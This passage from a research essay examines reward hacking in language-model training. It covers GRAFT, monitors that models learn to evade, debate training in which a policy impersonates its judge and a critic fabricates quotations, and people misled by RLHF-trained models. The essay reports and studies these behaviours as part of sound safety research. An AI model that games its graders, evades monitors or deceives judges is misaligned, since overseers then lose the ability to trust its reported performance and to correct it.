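Ward and colleagues observed this shift in an arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target, and it submits both its answer and the program that checks it. It can cheat by making the checker accept anything, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. An automatic monitor that flags suspected hacks detected only the first trick. With no monitor, Qwen3-8B learned to use that trick in most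 attempts. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, it stopped using that trick but learned to remove the rule about the numbers in about 26 percent of attempts, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

Ward and colleagues ranked the models trained with existing methods by reward and by how many hacks the monitor flagged, which is the information developers would have. The top-ranked model had been trained with the penalty and cheated in 28 percent of attempts. Developers who relied on the same monitor would have thought this model never cheated. The researchers chose tasks and monitors to produce this failure, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

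### Training on detected hacks without keeping them

Ward and colleagues' alternative to a penalty is GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It builds on gradient routing, a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) that restricts which parts of a network learn from particular examples. GRAFT freezes the original network and adds two small sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Training then works as follows:

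1. The model attempts a task with both sets active, and the flawed grader scores the attempt as usual.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag the attempt, the update changes both sets.
3. If the monitor flags the attempt, the update changes only the set that developers will delete, at double strength.
4. After training, developers delete that set.

The monitor's verdict affects which part of the model learns from an attempt but not how much reward it earns, so hiding a hack earns no extra reward. GRAFT also trains the model with the removable set switched off, on separate tasks where the known hacks don't work, so that the model can still function after the set is deleted.

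In the arithmetic game, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38 percent of attempts while both sets were active. After the researchers deleted one set, it cheated in 1.6 percent of attempts, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than at the start. When the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time, so most of the reduction in cheating came from directing the updates. Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when half of the prompts allowed cheating, but worse when all of them did.

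GRAFT can suppress even hacks that the monitor misses. The paper suggests three possible reasons:

- A model that already earns reward from detected hacks has less to gain from trying others.
- The removable neurons may make undetected hacks more likely too, so those hacks cause smaller updates to the rest of the model.
- The removable neurons may absorb more of what the model learns from undetected hacks.

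The first reason fits the arithmetic game, where the undetectable tricks never became common. The evidence for the other two is limited.

The method has clear failures. In one toy task, a very small model added numbers and got extra reward for using words such as "indeed" and "actually". When the researchers swapped which words the monitor could detect, the GRAFT model hacked about 60 percent of the time even after the deletion. In another task, the model tried to hack every prompt, so it never practiced the intended work. A penalty did slightly better in that task because it made honest attempts worthwhile.

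GRAFT also needs a way to identify hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to prepare the removable part using directions in the model's internal activity instead of labeled hacks. This suppressed about 63 percent of hacking, while methods with labels suppressed nearly all of it.

### How close the experiments come to random audits

Ward and colleagues tested random flagging rather than audits. In six toy tasks, a monitor flagged each detectable hack with a probability of 100, 50, 25 or 10 percent, and they compared GRAFT against a 2-point penalty. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every probability, and often reduced hacking substantially even at 10 percent, but it often did worse on the intended task.

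One of these tasks shows that the deterrence condition works only for exploits the monitor can detect. The model answers questions such as what color a banana is, and gets an extra 0.1 reward for each of four words it includes, up to 0.3. The monitor can detect "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but not "indeed". At a flagging rate of 10 percent, adding only "actually" lowers the expected reward, because the average penalty of 0.2 exceeds the 0.1 bonus. Adding "indeed" earns the same bonus with no penalty at any flagging rate.

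Another experiment resembles audits that identify every hack they examine but examine only a fifth of them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to imitate records of agents doing coding tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labeled a random 20 percent of those hacks. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while the original model and one trained only on honest records each cheated about 30 percent of the time. Without that prompt, the differences between methods were less clear. The researchers trained only one model per method and tested it on 99 tasks. Because the models imitated fixed records, they also couldn't respond to audits by looking for new exploits.

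In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that they used only small models and simple monitors. Neither experiment includes the central part of the audit proposal, in which a more accurate grader checks random episodes and its corrected score sets the reward. The case for the proposal therefore rests on theory rather than a large training experiment. The theory shows what follows if d stays high, but not whether d will stay high while a capable model searches for exploits that auditors miss.

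One direct test would be to train copies of one model at several audit rates, with and without the division by the group's standard deviation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) released two environments that might suit this test. In one, a small Qwen model can overwrite the tests that evaluate its code, and in the other it earns part of its reward for sycophancy in medical conversations.

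Audits can also be combined with GRAFT. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors to set the reward and others to direct the updates. Developers could set the reward with expensive audits and use a cheap monitor to choose which neurons to update from each attempt.

### Removing a pressure and reversing it

If audits worked perfectly in the date-counting task, the careful grader would correct the tenth test, then give two points for an accurate summary and one point for an inaccurate one. The table compares the uncorrected scores with the average corrected rewards.

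| Policy | Cheap score | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task-tracking | 10 | 12 |
| Local exploit (summary habit) | 11 | 11 |
| Grader-tracking, unaware of audits | 12 | 10 |
| Grader-tracking, aware of audits | 10 | 12 |

The summary habit now earns less than honest work, so training would tend to remove it. A grader-tracking policy that knows about the audits writes the correct function, reports the failed test and earns the same 12 points as the task-tracking policy. The audits have therefore removed the pressure toward grader-tracking but have not reversed it.

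This would still be a large improvement. In the earlier example, a model starts out 100 times as likely to develop the intended motivation as a reward-seeking one. Flawed grading cuts that factor to five, while perfect audits would keep it at 100. But if the model is already more likely to become a reward-seeker, perhaps because of earlier training, audits would preserve those odds too.

The timing of the audits therefore matters. Beigi and colleagues' model nearly stopped hacking when the tests were accurate, but resumed when the flawed tests came back. Audits that begin after a model has learned to track its grader might likewise change its behavior only while it expects them.

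Larger penalties don't solve this problem, because a policy that correctly anticipates audits never incurs them. To make training favor doing the task, developers need situations in which tracking the grader earns less reward. Working out what the grader will reward might use up time that the task requires, or the policy might mistake a planted trap for a real grading error. Audits would make these disadvantages matter more, because once real errors offer almost no gain, even an occasional mistake about a trap leaves the grader-tracking policy with less reward than one that just does the task.

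The importance of the remaining motive depends on what happens when oversight ends. Christiano describes his ideal learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly". This learner tracks the grader by design, but its target is a careful evaluator's judgment instead of a less careful grader's score. That may be acceptable while the careful evaluator remains in place. But he notes that rare consultations with a human don't stop a capable system from cutting the human out of the loop. Developers have to make that impossible or ensure that the system has no motive to do it.

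Researchers can't tell from how often a model hacks whether audits have changed its motive to track the grader, because a model that tracks the grader may not hack at all when its training is audited. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. If researchers can measure grader-tracking separately from hacking, for example by implanting opposing beliefs about the grader, they could use the framework to compare the pressure toward grader-tracking in training runs with and without audits.

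## Whether grading error must grow as AI surpasses its judges

Audits rely on careful graders to detect exploits that less careful ones miss. An experienced programmer can find the fault in a date-counting function within an hour, but may find little in an hour spent on a million lines of code from a much more capable model. If models' work becomes too hard for any available grader to check reliably, grading errors will grow as models improve, and the reward for exploiting those errors may grow too.

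### The case for growth

A more capable model can produce work that its judge can't follow. A teacher can mark arithmetic line by line but may have to accept a long proof in an unfamiliar field because it looks competent. A more capable model is also better at finding its judge's flaws, since it can try more approaches and predict the judge's reactions more accurately. Developers also give stronger models harder tasks, because a model learns little from problems it always solves. Honest attempts therefore still fail often, so an exploit can more easily earn a higher average reward than honest work, even if the grader is no worse than before.

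The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding agents can now produce complex solutions without difficulty, and that checking those solutions reliably has become the harder problem. Every test or judge is a stand-in for what the user wants, and users often can't fully describe what they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. Training then widens the gap between the stand-in and the user's intent. The team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the model becomes more capable.

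That conclusion applies to fixed graders. Developers can replace or improve a grader, so whether error must grow depends on whether graders can improve as fast as the models they score.

### Typical outputs and optimized outputs

Training can shift a model toward outputs that its grader misjudges. Grading error can therefore rise on that model's outputs even while it falls on outputs from models that were not trained against the grader.

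Suppose a judge accepts 2 percent of a model's wrong answers. The model can write many wrong answers to each question, predict which ones the judge will accept, and submit one of those. If it considers n independent candidates, the chance that the judge would accept at least one is 1 − 0.98^n. The table gives this chance for three judges.

| Judge's error on typical wrong answers | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
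|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

In this example, the judge's error on optimized outputs stays level only if its accuracy grows in proportion to the breadth of the model's search. If the model searches ten times as widely, the judge must become ten times as accurate to keep that error the same.

The example exaggerates the danger because wrong answers to the same question often resemble each other, so a thousand of them don't give a thousand independent chances to fool the grader, and because no model predicts its judge perfectly. But the formula also shows that the growth would stop completely if the grader never accepted a wrong answer, since a model would then find no exploit however long it searched.

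### A proof that nobody had to follow

Some graders come close to this because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous effort, but anyone with a computer can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors together, even if they couldn't have found them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a much larger example. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the release consisted of a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no accompanying paper. The code ran to 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean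 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas, so certification did not require anyone to understand those ideas first.

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from fixed rules. Persuasive wording doesn't affect the kernel. A longer proof takes more computing time, but its last step is no harder to check than its first. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 separate modules, and one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. A human reader or an AI judge would probably become less reliable over a text that long.

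A model trained to satisfy Lean could still earn reward by exploiting a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026), who develops Lean tools, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that a short spike of them turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an agent asked for a proof might look for a bug instead, but Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless someone told it to.

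After AI helped expose flaws in the old graders, developers built better ones. They wrote more independent checkers, so a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. They also wrote checkers that come with formal proofs of their own reliability. The checkers ran on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof provably can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory is sound. That guarantee doesn't weaken as the models writing proofs improve.

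### Proving the wrong thing

A formal check can show that a proof establishes a particular statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. In the date-counting task, developers could ask the agent to prove that its function meets a written specification. If the specification assumes that every year has 365 days, the agent can write a function that returns 365 for the leap-year span and prove that it meets the specification. The error is then in the specification instead of the test, and the proof checker can't detect it.

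An incomplete specification causes the same problem. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people could deal with this separately. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis meant long before any model tried to prove it, but few users of a coding agent could specify what they want as precisely.

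*The Verification Horizon* argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given nontrivial behavior. Developers can work around this limit because they don't need to judge every possible program. They can require the model to submit a proof with its code and reject any code without one. The more serious difficulty is writing the specification that the code must be proved to meet.

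A model could write the specification too, but then someone has to judge whether it matches the request. That judgment is open to the same errors as other grading, although a person who couldn't follow a million lines of code might still be able to read a few pages of specification carefully.

### Judgments without a checker

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a specification. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

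The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models at general agent work, which suggests that a model can be good at producing work without being good at judging it.

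Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answer the same question, models may give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

Expert judgment was itself unreliable. Researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53 percent of the time before discussion and, for strongly held preferences, 68 percent afterward. The benchmark also counts the experts' preference as the right answer, so a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The benchmark can therefore show that a model judges worse than experts, but it can't measure how well people judge a model that has surpassed them.

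Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that models can judge work of this kind, because benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The research group Epoch AI instead tests models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. These tests take more effort than most standard benchmarks, and models do worse on them. None of the six models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met Epoch's standard for its employees.

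Judgment can improve where results eventually become known. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) examines points in long tasks where an agent could take either of two directions, and labels the better one using the later outcome. A model trained to make these choices made better ones on unseen tasks, and its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. But AI safety research often concerns systems that don't exist yet, so the outcomes needed to train a judge may arrive too late.

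### Training against a weaker AI judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a policy overtakes its judge. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but kept out of training, except in a comparison run. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems, and the policy began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

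When the policy trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though only the answers had changed. The policy had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of attempts contained these comments, and by 60 percent nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

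This is direct evidence that a fixed grader's error on optimized outputs can grow, and it supports the claim that training selects exploits. It does not establish a general motivation to satisfy graders, because posing as the judge could be a single habit that happened to work on this grader.

The researchers then added debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both sides and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favor the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on new problems.

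| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training against the judge alone.

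Next, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge. Some simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, and critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than the judge alone.

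### When the critic fools the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and training led it to disregard this instruction. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, so the researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

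Even then, the critic did not always argue honestly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter article by Brown-Cohen and Kenton on the same experiment, describes critiques in capital letters that called a solution's flaw catastrophic and irrefutable. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. The length limit controls this behavior but may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

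Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as it makes the solver more accurate, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for one side. The comparison works only if it is harder to convince the judge of false criticism than of true criticism, and another test gives reason to doubt this. The researchers trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to recognize correct solutions well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

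According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Models that surpass their judges should meet this condition more easily, so debate could become more useful as the gap widens. But the critic would probably also get better at misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

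Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, to find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Debate is meant to prevent this by using the policy's ability, as it grows, to help the judge. But debate depends on both sides trying to win, so two misaligned models could defeat it by colluding.

### Human judges

People can fail to correct a model even when it hasn't been trained to persuade them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose between two answers to each question, questioned an OpenAI model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers had chosen questions so that its own answer was correct on three out of every four.

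People were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterward. They would have reached 75 percent by accepting its answer every time, so their attempts to catch its mistakes slightly lowered their accuracy. The half of participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

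These are errors on typical outputs from an old model, and most participants weren't experts. A new analysis looks at an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. This result is more worrying for the future, because that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

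In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure human error on optimized outputs. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the work. On tasks where both the original and the trained model were wrong, people's acceptance of the wrong output rose from 41 to 65 percent for one version of the story task and from 30 to 48 percent for programs.

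Critics who examined the code found that the reward model in the story task never saw the stories, and that the policy saw too little of them to answer about 87 percent of the questions. With so little chance of learning to answer correctly, the policy was likely to learn to sound correct instead. When the critics repeated one version of the task with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose above 70 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the shortened stories but made the other changes, so the missing text does not fully explain the hacking.

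The critics didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and the original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic setup. The programming task also had some shortened instructions, but the critics doubted that these explained most of its effect. The experiment is therefore still some evidence that training can make wrong programs more convincing to people, but its figures for the story task are a poor guide to ordinary training.

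### Code graders that change with the model

Grading software falls between checking formal proofs and relying on pure judgment, because a computer can run a program even if nobody can fully specify what the program should do. *The Verification Horizon* finds that most graders have only two of three desirable qualities: being practical at training scale, faithful to the user's intent, and hard to exploit. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. AI judges are also practical and cover more, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and hard to exploit but too slow for training.

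More evidence can improve a grader without making it more intelligent. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, judges that read the code or looked at screenshots rewarded longer code, so the models wrote more and more of it. The team then used a judge that could see recordings of a program clicking buttons and filling in forms on the page. Code length stayed stable, and the models scored higher on new tasks.

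For repairs to existing software, the team used a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt and penalizes shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examines recent attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

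Both figures depend on the monitor that the policy trained against, so any shortcut missing from the monitor's list is counted as honest work. Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game showed that a penalty can push a policy toward exploits that a monitor can't detect. Regularly updating the monitor should reduce this risk, but only an independent check could show by how much.

Larger projects are even harder to grade. The Qwen team asked AI evaluators to choose the best of up to four versions of a complete program. The evaluators often read code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the rate of correct choices from 57.9 to 67.4 percent, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6 percent. Developers therefore can't rely on more detailed instructions to remove an evaluator's errors.

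The team recommends updating graders continually as models improve. Updates can remove the reward for a known exploit, but they also change which flaws a model can exploit. Like varied training environments, repeated updates could favor a policy that works out how the current grader behaves. A developer could therefore keep grading error low and still train a model that tracks the grader.

### Where growth looks avoidable

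The evidence points to different outcomes for different kinds of task.

| Task | What grading can rely on | Growth of error on optimized outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proving an agreed statement | A verified proof checker | Looks avoidable |
| Writing software to a formal specification | A proof checker and people who review the specification | Avoidable for the proof, uncertain for the specification |
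| Ordinary programming | Tests, monitoring and running the product | Likely with a fixed grader, perhaps containable with updates |
| Long tasks with measurable results | Outcomes recorded later | Avoidable if results arrive soon enough to train the grader |
| Research direction, advice and questions of value | Human or AI opinion | Looks likely |

Debate might improve the outlook for the last row, but the DeepMind experiment tested it only on mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong. In subjective work, an AI judge may have much more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

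Researchers could test whether error grows by following several generations of models. They would use each model to judge its successor, train the successor for a comparable period, and then measure what share of its wrong answers the judge accepts. Testing the same judge on wrong answers from before training would separate its ordinary errors from those that optimization adds. If the share after training rose from one generation to the next on tasks of similar relative difficulty, graders would be falling behind, but if it stayed level or fell, the case for inevitable growth would be much weaker. The DeepMind experiment provides this kind of measurement for a single pair of models.

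The test also needs a trustworthy way to identify wrong answers. Mathematics problems with hidden answers provide one, and so do programs with planted bugs. For subjective tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge that is kept out of training and treating its verdicts as the truth. But strong judges share many errors, and a policy that exploited a flaw common to the training judge and the stronger one would appear to be doing good work. Tasks whose real outcomes emerge months later would provide a check that doesn't depend on another judge.
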